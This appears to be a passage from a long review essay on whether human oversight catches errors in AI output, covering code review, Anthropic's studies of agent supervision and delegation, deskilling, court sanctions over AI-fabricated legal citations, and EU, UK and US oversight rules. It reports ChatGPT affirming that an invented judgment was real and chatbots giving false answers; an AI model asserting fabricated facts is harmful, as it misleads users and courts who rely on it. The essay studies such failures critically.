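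Programmers also often repair a defect with a further change instead of reverting the change that caused it. He and colleagues estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer wrote 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, the developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature. But this is a rough test, because they didn't know which files each change affected.

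The merge rate is an even weaker measure, because it would stay high whether the code was good or reviewers approved everything.

He and colleagues seem right to conclude that the figures are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that counts of reverts and follow-up fixes can miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Even if quality did hold up, human reviewers may not be the reason, since the automated reviewers could have caught the defects or the AI could have written better code.

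A single company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target is also unusual. Records from open-source projects, whose code and reviews are public, show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of their pull requests without detectable AI use got a formal review from someone other than the author. The rate for pull requests with detectable AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors may account for it.

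*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects did not explicitly review most of the pull requests that people wrote with AI before closing them. Contributors who didn't own the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for changes written without AI. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four out of five coding agents drew more comments than those from people, although projects merged the agents' work faster. The extra comments may mean that reviewers were careful or that the changes needed more explanation. The studies also define AI-written code and review differently, so their findings don't directly contradict each other.

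### Approving and interrupting agents

People who use a coding agent can review its code after it finishes, but they can also supervise it while it works, either by approving each action in advance or by watching it and stopping it if necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, choose between these two methods of supervision. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can switch this off.

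Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

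Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. In the terms used earlier, users move from being in the loop to being on it. This is plausible, because someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. But the most experienced users may differ from the others in other ways. Anthropic acknowledges that they may have harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months of signing up may also have preferred to give the AI little supervision from the start.

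Users also interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. About 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users stop the agent to correct it or give it missing context in only about three turns out of 100, if those shares also hold for them. Nobody knows how many turns needed correcting, so the low rate could mean that the agent made few mistakes or that users missed many of them.

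When other companies built agents on Anthropic's models, Anthropic could see only the agents' individual actions, such as running a command or sending an email. Claude judged whether a person seemed to be involved in each of nearly a million sampled actions. It found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. People may therefore supervise least closely where the work is hardest to get right, although Anthropic also found that only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible.

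Anthropic sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people read these results. It concludes from the study that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, and it claims that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that OpenAI and the chief executive of Microsoft promote a similar idea. The Decoder also describes the difference in interruptions more cautiously than Anthropic does, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

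The argument against compulsory approvals has support from people without Anthropic's commercial interest in Claude. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention to them. Requiring someone to approve fifty requests an hour may therefore result in very little judgement. But users who switch off the requests aren't necessarily watching more closely. Mitchell and colleagues instead want developers to build agents around the needs of the person supervising them.

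### Conversations in which people hand over decisions

Logs of ordinary chatbot conversations show people handing over decisions about their own lives as well as their work. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, Claude models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers saw only ratings and summaries.

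One rating measures whether users delegate moral judgements to the AI, for example by repeatedly asking whether they are a good person or whether a partner is abusive. Another measures whether they hand over decisions and actions that depend on their values, such as what to say in a break-up message. Each is rated "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". For action, asking "should I send this now?" is rated mild, and outsourcing many decisions in different areas of life is rated severe.

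Severe cases of each kind occurred in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate cases were more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one of the study's three main measures (the third concerns false beliefs). The rate for software development was below 1%. In the moderate and severe cases, users commonly asked for a complete script, accepted it with a reply such as "perfect", and seldom objected to the advice.

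These ratings measure the potential for harm. Someone who asks for a script may still be using her own judgement, since she may know exactly what she wants to say and only want better wording. Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs that users had acted against their own values, such as regret after sending a message, and found them in 0.018% of conversations. One of the summaries describes users who said "it wasn't me" about messages the AI had drafted. The true rate is probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

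Users' ratings don't reliably show whether they kept control. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average in conversations that showed users had acted against their values. People may therefore like having a decision made for them until they see the result. A company that judged its chatbot mainly by immediate ratings could end up encouraging users to defer to the chatbot.

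Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The increase occurred within high-risk subjects too, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it. It roughly coincided with the release of new models, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed, and users may have become more comfortable talking about their problems. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

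Unlike the study of agents, this one contains findings that are awkward for Anthropic. But the low rate of severe cases, which is reassuring for the company, depends on Claude's ratings of its own conversations. In a test, more than 95% of those ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so Claude could rate a "moderate" case as "mild" or "severe" and still be within that margin. The researchers published their instructions to the models, so other companies could repeat the analysis on their own data.

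### Checking that leaves no trace

*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026), a third study of Anthropic's logs, directly counted signs of checking among 11 kinds of behaviour in 9,830 longer conversations from a week in January 2026. In about one conversation in eight, Claude produced something like a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations gave more detailed instructions, but they were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points), point out missing context (5.2 points) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1 points).

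One explanation is that a finished-looking product seems to need less checking, as the benefits letter did. Another is that people checked the product somewhere else, where the log would not record it. For example, someone who receives a program can run it, and a caseworker can look up the deadline in a printed copy of the statute.

A small survey by the same company, *How people check Claude's work*, suggests that this gap in the logs matters. Anthropic asked 129 participants in its Claude Academy, which teaches people to use its products, how they judge whether Claude is right. They usually checked its work against something external. Lack of expertise in the subject was their biggest obstacle, which fits the finding from the professional trials that knowledge of the field protects people best. Catching an error too late often led them to adopt new checking habits.

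If people usually check outputs outside the chat, chat logs miss the most useful checks and record the least useful, such as asking the model whether it is sure. The survey can cover checks made outside the chat, but it relies on what people say they do. Its participants had also chosen to learn about using Claude, so they may be more careful than most users. Because the survey concerns how people check, it can't establish what share of outputs they verify.

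Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked knowledge workers for examples of tasks they had done with generative AI. For each task, workers reported whether they had thought critically and how much effort this took compared with working without AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

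This finding concerns reported effort, and people can be wrong about how carefully they have checked, as some pilots in the flight simulations were. Workers may also report less effort because the AI did a tedious part of the task well, which would not be a problem. The association also does not show that confidence in AI causes people to think less, since they may trust it most with easy tasks, which need little thought anyway.

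Measured effort can differ from reported effort. A reviewer at He's company might sincerely say that she reviews as carefully as ever and point to the same three commented reviews a month, but the records would show that she now approves twice as many changes without a comment. Finding out whether she still reads those changes would require measuring her reading, as Dissanayake and colleagues did by recording what programmers ran and looked at.

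### Loss of skill through long use

If people lose the knowledge needed to spot errors, a requirement to check will protect others less each year. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is already happening, and that supervising AI wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Their position paper draws on other people's studies of several kinds of automation, which report lost skills, weaker critical thinking and less ability to notice when something is abnormal. It also cites early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions. That difference may only mean that the task was easier, so it isn't evidence of a lasting loss.

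*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) comes closer to measuring lost skill in experienced professionals. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI tool that highlighted possible growths on the live video. Without the tool, doctors detected growths that can turn into cancer in a smaller share of patients after its introduction than before.

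The doctors may have come to rely on the highlighting and searched less actively when it was off. But nobody randomly assigned clinics or doctors to use the AI, so other changes could have contributed. The patients examined without AI in the later period might have had fewer growths, or the doctors might have been busier. The software was also an image detector, not a generative model, and watching a screen for highlighted spots is a different skill from checking whether a letter is right.

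For generative AI, the evidence is more indirect. An Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That is half of a normal working week, in which they might otherwise have written more code themselves. Research cited by He and colleagues found that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding of the code and their sense that it is theirs. Understanding a particular program less well could make a developer worse at reviewing it, even if her general ability to write code stayed the same.

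AI can also lead people to resume work they had given up. At He's company, managers' pull requests rose by about 86% when they started using AI, more than any other group's. The number of pull requests doesn't show whether some of them are regaining old skills or approving code they couldn't have written.

Some lost skills don't matter for the final judgement. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. A caseworker could likewise lose her skill at writing courteous opening sentences without harming the applicant, but she still needs the knowledge that lets her notice when "60 days" looks wrong. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a job with AI from the start may never acquire such knowledge.

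To show that generative AI causes such a loss, researchers would have to test people without AI at the start and again after months of use, and compare them with similar people who used it less. Researchers can't show this from usage logs, which cover only what people do while using the tool.

### What an office could learn from its records

Suppose the benefits office logs every draft and finds that caseworkers corrected the deadline in 10% of letters in January but only 3% in June. The log reliably shows that caseworkers now make fewer corrections, but not whether this is good news. The system may have improved, so that only 3% of drafts now have a wrong deadline and caseworkers correct them all. Or 10% of drafts may still be wrong, with caseworkers now catching only three in ten.

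A survey wouldn't show which situation the office is in, because caseworkers in both could honestly say that they fix every mistake they see. The office would have to check the deadlines in a sample of signed letters against the statute. In a sample of 300, it should find no wrong deadlines in the first situation and about 21 in the second.

Even then, the office would know only that caseworkers were missing errors in June. The cause could be growing trust in the system, a higher quota or the arrival of inexperienced staff. If the office had introduced the system in one team at a time, it could compare teams in the same month, much as He and colleagues compared developers. That would help rule out causes that affected everyone at once, such as a change in the law, but the first teams to get the system might also have been the busiest.

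## Court cases and rules on who answers for an AI output

A benefits office has to sample its signed letters to find errors that nobody noticed. In other cases, an opponent, a customer or a judge notices the error, and the rulings that follow often describe how it got through and who had to answer for it.

### Invented legal citations

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier judgments, and a language model can make up a judgment with a plausible name, court and date. This became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline in New York over a knee injury. One of his lawyers did the research with ChatGPT and asked it whether one of the fabricated judgments was real, and it replied that it was. A colleague signed the brief without looking up the cases. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin,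 lists ten fabricated judgments in the matter.

In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, he found that they had acted in bad faith because they deliberately avoided learning the truth and then misled the court.

England's leading ruling came two years later and joined two cases. In the first, a man took the London Borough of Haringey to court because it would not house him while reviewing its decision on his homelessness claim. His barrister cited five judgments that did not exist. She also wrote that the law required the council to house him during the review, although the statute only allows it to. As New Law Journal (2025) reported, the first judge could not establish that AI had produced the citations. He still ordered the legal team to pay the costs they had wasted and referred them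 to their regulators.

In the second case, a client suing Qatar National Bank and another party for £89.4 million relied on a solicitor to know the law, but the solicitor relied on the client's legal research. New Law Journal reported that the research included 18 fake cases.

The High Court considered both cases in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). It held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before using them. The court compared this to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure everyone complies, and warned that judges may ask in future whether they have done so. A policy that covers only the user's responsibility leaves out these managers.

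The penalties depend partly on what the lawyer believed. She can be in contempt of court, which can mean up to two years in prison, only if she knows that the material is false or lacks an honest belief that it is true. A careless lawyer who sincerely trusted a chatbot would therefore not be in contempt, but she could still have to pay costs and face her regulator. In the Haringey case, the court found the barrister's conduct serious enough to justify contempt proceedings, but chose to refer her to her regulator instead of starting them.

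American courts have also penalised lawyers for how they responded when someone noticed the errors. In February 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 who had used AI to draft most or all of a reply brief and had not verified it. Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026) reports 21 errors. The court found her explanations evasive and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility.

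The client suffered more in *Flycatcher v. Affable Ave.*, a trademark case that a New York court decided the same month. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a defence lawyer who cited 60 cases in a brief, 14 of which did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of review with AI, the kind of tool that makes such mistakes, but never checked the citations himself. When the court asked him to explain, he sent a reply that contained another false citation. The judge found bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a ruling on the merits. In October the judge also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

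Several human reviewers can miss an invented case. England's Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) cited two non-existent judgments when it opposed a pair of appeals. The AI Incident Database describes generative AI as the likely source and reports that the CPS apologised, citing inadequate verification by a reviewing lawyer. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* describes how a junior barrister then copied the citations into a second document. The court also had the citations when it decided whether the appeals could go ahead, and nobody noticed that the judgments did not exist.

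The junior barrister eventually raised doubts internally, shortly before the other side did. The prosecution left the citations out of its next document but did not tell the court that they were false. The High Court said the citations had not affected the appeals. Legal Futures found no indication that the judge had applied the guidance from *Ayinde* to decide whether to take further action.

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers broke professional rules over AI-generated authorities in a single brief, but a federal magistrate judge in Delaware fined only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. A court can therefore hold a lawyer answerable without making him take the blame for colleagues who had more opportunity to check.

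Models can invent facts as well as case law. In a murder appeal in New Mexico, ChatGPT made up police testimony, and the state's highest court fined the lawyer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A reader needs the trial record to check whether a witness said something, because searching a database of judgments won't settle it.

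### What the number of cases can show

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The database had about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

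Many entries record only a warning. Of the 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026, Vaquill counted 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Only 116 of the entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. People without a lawyer may lack the training to recognise a suspicious citation and have no one to ask about it.

Somebody noticed the problem in all of these cases, so they aren't enough to calculate an error rate. Researchers would also need to know how many court documents people prepare with AI and how many false citations go unnoticed. The true total would be close to 2,334 if courts noticed almost every case, but nearly 117,000 if they noticed one in fifty.

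The figures fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. He told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

He may be right about the decline, but the recent figures are probably incomplete. The four quarterly numbers add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database had only about 712 at the end of December 2025. If the quarters refer to decision dates, he must have added more than 200 older decisions since then, and he may add more to the recent quarters too. The fourth quarter was also only a little more than half over.

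The kinds of errors may also be changing. Anyone can expose an invented judgment by searching for its name, but someone has to read a real judgment to find out that it doesn't support the lawyer's argument. Charlotin records both kinds. People in the experiment by Beck and colleagues likewise caught far fewer of the errors that required understanding the rules than of the garbled figures. Better tools could therefore reduce the number of recorded cases partly by making the remaining mistakes harder to notice.

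UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that tested legal research tools on questions the researchers chose. The article found that the tools gave false answers at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they search for documents before they answer. These rates are for answers that no lawyer had checked, and the tools may have improved since the tests.

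Courts are also better than most institutions at finding such errors, because each side pays someone to look for weaknesses in the other's argument and most judgments are easy to look up. By contrast, the applicant who received a letter with a 60-day deadline had nobody reading it on his behalf.

### A consultant's report and an airline's chatbot

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a review it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. The review covered the computer system used to penalise benefit recipients who miss appointments or other obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that didn't exist. It also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

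The department had relied on Deloitte, which had relied partly on a language model. Apparently nobody at either had looked up the references before publication. In the corrected version, published in October, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. It repaid the last instalment of its fee, so it answered to the department under their contract.

Deloitte said the errors did not affect the findings, and the department said the recommendations were unchanged. But references are supposed to show readers why they should accept a finding. Rudge pointed out that the corrected version replaced some of the invented references with several real ones apiece, which suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular evidence. Someone who had lost benefits under the system would have reason to ask what the reviewers knew when they reached their conclusions.

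*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian decision from February 2024, concerned a customer who relied on an airline's chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Under the airline's policy, which was on a page the chatbot linked to, customers could not apply after travelling. Air Canada refused to give him the reduction, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

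Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member called this a "remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the linked page, since a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is more accurate than another. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

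The decision doesn't explain how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have been generative, since Moffatt used it in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. But the reasoning would apply equally to a language model, because it depended on who published the answer.

Moffatt and the lawyer in *Fletcher* both trusted a machine's output, but only the lawyer was at fault for doing so, because she had told a court in her own name that the law supported her client. Moffatt was a customer using a service for its intended purpose. By the same reasoning, the benefits office would have to answer for a wrong deadline in its letter even if the applicant could have found the right one on a government website. The law governing appeals would determine whether the applicant could recover his right of appeal.

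### Rules on automated decisions

The cases apply general duties, such as honesty towards a court or reasonable care towards a customer. Several newer rules specifically require human involvement and assign that duty to different parties.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The developer of a high-risk system | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively |
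| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using the system | Give oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | The organisation that makes the automated decision | Avoid decisions based solely on automated processing if they have serious effects, with exceptions |
| UK data protection law | The organisation that makes the decision | Involve a person meaningfully or provide safeguards |
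| California's 2026 rule on dismissals | The employer | Do not let AI alone decide to dismiss someone |
| Rules for court filings | The lawyer who signs, and her managers | Verify the authorities, and make sure that staff do so |
| Rules for scientific publication | The authors | Review AI-generated material, disclose its use and answer for it |

The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Article 14 requires developers to enable the people overseeing such a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

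Awareness may not help reviewers much, since teaching Skitka's students about the two kinds of error only partly reduced their mistakes. Article 14 doesn't set a share of errors that people must catch. A developer could provide a clear warning and a working override button, and reviewers might still approve nearly everything. Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to choose suitable people and support them, which arguably includes giving them enough time. Neither article makes an individual caseworker liable for missing an error.

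The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as deciding on benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, nobody can enforce Article 14 for the benefits office's system. The Act also exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, so even after that date, a tool that only drafts a letter once a caseworker has made the decision might fall outside the high-risk category, although the wrong deadline would harm the applicant just as much.

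Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must still have safeguards, which for contracts and consent include at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision.

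The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole in the rule. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* argues that companies can avoid the GDPR's protections by setting up a human review department instead of considering the technology's risks. European regulators have tried to prevent this with guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

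The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Had the court accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company might have owed her the protection of Article 22, because the bank could have said that one of its employees made the decision. The bank also probably couldn't have explained how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

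Under the judgment, the duty can therefore fall on the company that produces an automated assessment, even if its customer takes the final step. Suppose a vendor's system scored each benefits claim and caseworkers refused nearly every claim with a low score. The score might then count as the decision, even though a caseworker signed the refusal letter. Courts would still have to determine how strongly the caseworkers relied on the score. A log showing few overrides would be relevant evidence but not conclusive.

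Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The data protection regulator's 2020 guidance says that for human involvement to be meaningful, reviewers must take an active part and have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation. They must also weigh and interpret the recommendation and consider all the available data and other relevant factors. A caseworker with 90 seconds per letter and no access to the file would fail this test. The test overlaps with the tracing condition of meaningful human control, but it focuses more on the reviewer's part in a decision than on whether the system responds to the right reasons.

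The UK Act also lets organisations make more decisions without meaningful human involvement than before, although it keeps tighter limits where they use sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell people about each such decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. For many decisions, an office can therefore choose between having a person make a real judgement beforehand and offering a human review afterwards to those who ask. Applicants can use that review only if they realise that something may be wrong.

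In 2026, California banned dismissals decided by AI alone. The ban puts the duty on the employer, so a company can't defend itself by saying that the software chose whom to dismiss. The word "alone" raises the same problem as "solely" in the GDPR. If a manager approves an AI's list of twenty names in a minute, a person has taken part in the decision, but the employees have gained very little. The protection depends on how much a manager has to do before the decision counts as his own.

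Chiodo and colleagues argue that Article 14 and Article 22 cover only some of the ways people and AI systems work together. They want the law to recognise how well each arrangement works and assign responsibility accordingly, so that the person in the loop isn't blamed for failures outside her control.

### Duties of lawyers and scientific authors

Professional rules put more of the burden on the individual. In American federal courts, Rule 11 makes lawyers who sign a document responsible for making reasonable inquiries about its contents. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), an appeals court held that this includes reading the authorities they cite. The judge in *Flycatcher* relied on that ruling and stressed that she objected only to filing the results of AI-assisted research unverified, not to the research itself.

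Rule 11 does not let lawyers delegate their duties for the court papers they sign. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes a lawyer who let others use his court account to file papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One of the papers still contained a chatbot's remark that it had produced a more coherent version of the text. The magistrate judge used the remark as evidence that the lawyer had abandoned his duties.

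According to Vaquill, the American Bar Association said in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that law firm managers must set clear policies on AI use, and that the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. Buying a specialist product doesn't remove the duty to check. In *United States v. Farris*, where a lawyer had used a tool from a major legal publisher, the appeals court warned that the risk of errors remained. UNC Law Library reports that one state has changed its court rules to require verification in filings that the authorities exist and are accurately cited. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI use but decided against it.

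Under the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, authors must disclose how they used AI and take responsibility for any material it produced. The model's developer has no corresponding duty to the journal. The committee tells authors to review and edit the material carefully, because AI can produce authoritative-sounding text that is incorrect, incomplete or biased.

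These rules require users to check AI output, whereas Article 14 requires developers to make checking possible. A duty to check is reasonable for citations, because a lawyer or scientist can look them up in public sources, has the training to understand them, and can delay filing or submission until she has finished. The same duty would be less reasonable for a caseworker whose manager controls her time and her access to the file. For her, the High Court's remarks about managers may matter more than the rule about individual lawyers.

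Courts are also more likely than journals to discover a breach, because the opposing side may gain an advantage by finding a false citation. A peer reviewer has no such incentive to look up every reference, and readers may trust the reference list because the article has passed review.

### Green's criticism of oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), which predates most of these cases, examined 41 policies on how governments use algorithms. The policies took three approaches: restricting decisions made solely by automated systems, emphasising that officials keep their discretion, and requiring human input to be meaningful.

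Green found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that the policies expect of them. Green also found that, as a result, the policies make flawed or controversial systems seem acceptable without fixing them and shift blame from agencies and vendors to the officials who use the systems.

Suppose a charity complained that an office's system leaves medical notes out of the summaries caseworkers see. The office could truthfully reply that a caseworker reviews every letter, and the charity might accept that. The rule requiring a person to approve each letter would then help the office keep a system it should have changed or never bought.

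Green's evidence came from older systems, such as those that score a defendant's risk of reoffending. The later experiments with generative AI partly support him, but some reviewers, such as the senior radiology residents, resisted wrong advice. Whether people can oversee an AI system therefore depends on the task, what they know and whether they have the evidence in front of them.

This variation supports his proposed remedy, which puts the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting a system, the agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that empirical evidence supports its plans for human oversight. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For example, an office that claimed its caseworkers catch wrong deadlines would first have to test them with their usual quota and access to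 files. If they caught one in five, the office could no longer present their approval as an adequate safeguard against these errors.

Such a burden has drawbacks. A small office may not be able to afford a good test, and a model update could make the result outdated. Approval might also delay a system that makes fewer errors than the staff do alone. But the office needs this information anyway to decide whether human review is worthwhile. It could also fairly ask for the existing process to be tested the same way, so that nobody compares the new system with a perfect caseworker.

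US policymakers still rely on human review. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) calls it the default safeguard in recent rules for public-sector AI, including state legislation, but doubts that it preserves accountability.

Defenders of these rules can reply that a named decision-maker is useful even if she misses errors, because affected people then have someone to challenge. When an applicant calls to say that his decision letter leaves out his stay in hospital, he points the caseworker to a specific fact in his file. She is far more likely to find the mistake then than when she was reviewing forty drafts. If she has the power to withdraw the decision, she can correct the mistake even though she missed it earlier.

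This reply doesn't establish that she should have signed the letter before it went out. Moffatt succeeded by challenging the airline, and didn't have to identify an employee who had approved the chatbot's answer. Having someone to challenge also does little to help the applicant with an error he can't recognise. He had no reason to question the 60-day deadline until the tribunal rejected his appeal.

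The reply is therefore a good reason to give every applicant the name of someone who can reopen their case, and it is compatible with Green's burden of proof. An office could name that person and still have to prove that its staff's checks find mistakes before telling the public that staff check its letters. If the first test showed that the checks didn't find mistakes, the office would have to change how caseworkers check letters or stop relying on their checks.

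## Trials of ways to keep people checking

An office whose caseworkers miss wrong deadlines can change the wording of the drafts, the screen that shows them or the way it organises the work, and researchers have tried all three kinds of remedy. A good remedy makes people reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones, so a trial has to measure both. Suppose caseworkers override 20% of wrong drafts and 7% of right ones, and a stern warning doubles both rates. In 1,000 drafts, 100 of them wrong, they would catch 20 more errors but also override 63 more right drafts.

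### Stating uncertainty

The probability that a language model assigns to its answer roughly indicates whether the answer is right. Users rarely see this probability and have to judge from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information users miss. In their main experiments, 301 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now out of date.

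One measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities scored 75% to 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%.

Another measure, expected calibration error, compares confidence with accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and add up, for all groups,

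(share of all answers in the group) × (gap between average confidence and share right).

Suppose someone gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, but only 60% of them are right. She gives another 40 answers a 50% chance, and half of them are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. In the experiments, people's calibration error was much larger than the models'. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

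Steyvers and colleagues had language models write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" at the start of an answer, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People were less confident in answers that expressed doubt. They were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

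In this experiment, the stated certainty was unrelated to the model's actual probability. To estimate the effect of matching the two, the researchers kept only the ratings where they already happened to match. In those cases, people judged the models' reliability better on both measures. But this was a simulation, and no participant used a system whose expressions of doubt were consistently informative.

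Better judgements about the model didn't lead to better answers, either. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also answered the questions themselves, and they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer. Marking the deadline as uncertain in a draft helps a caseworker only if she knows the rule or can look it up.

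### Warnings and highlighting

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three changes to a model's advice and measured whether people relied on it too much or too little. The 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated the contents of jars in two photographs. Everyone answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the LSAT questions, the advice was right half the time.

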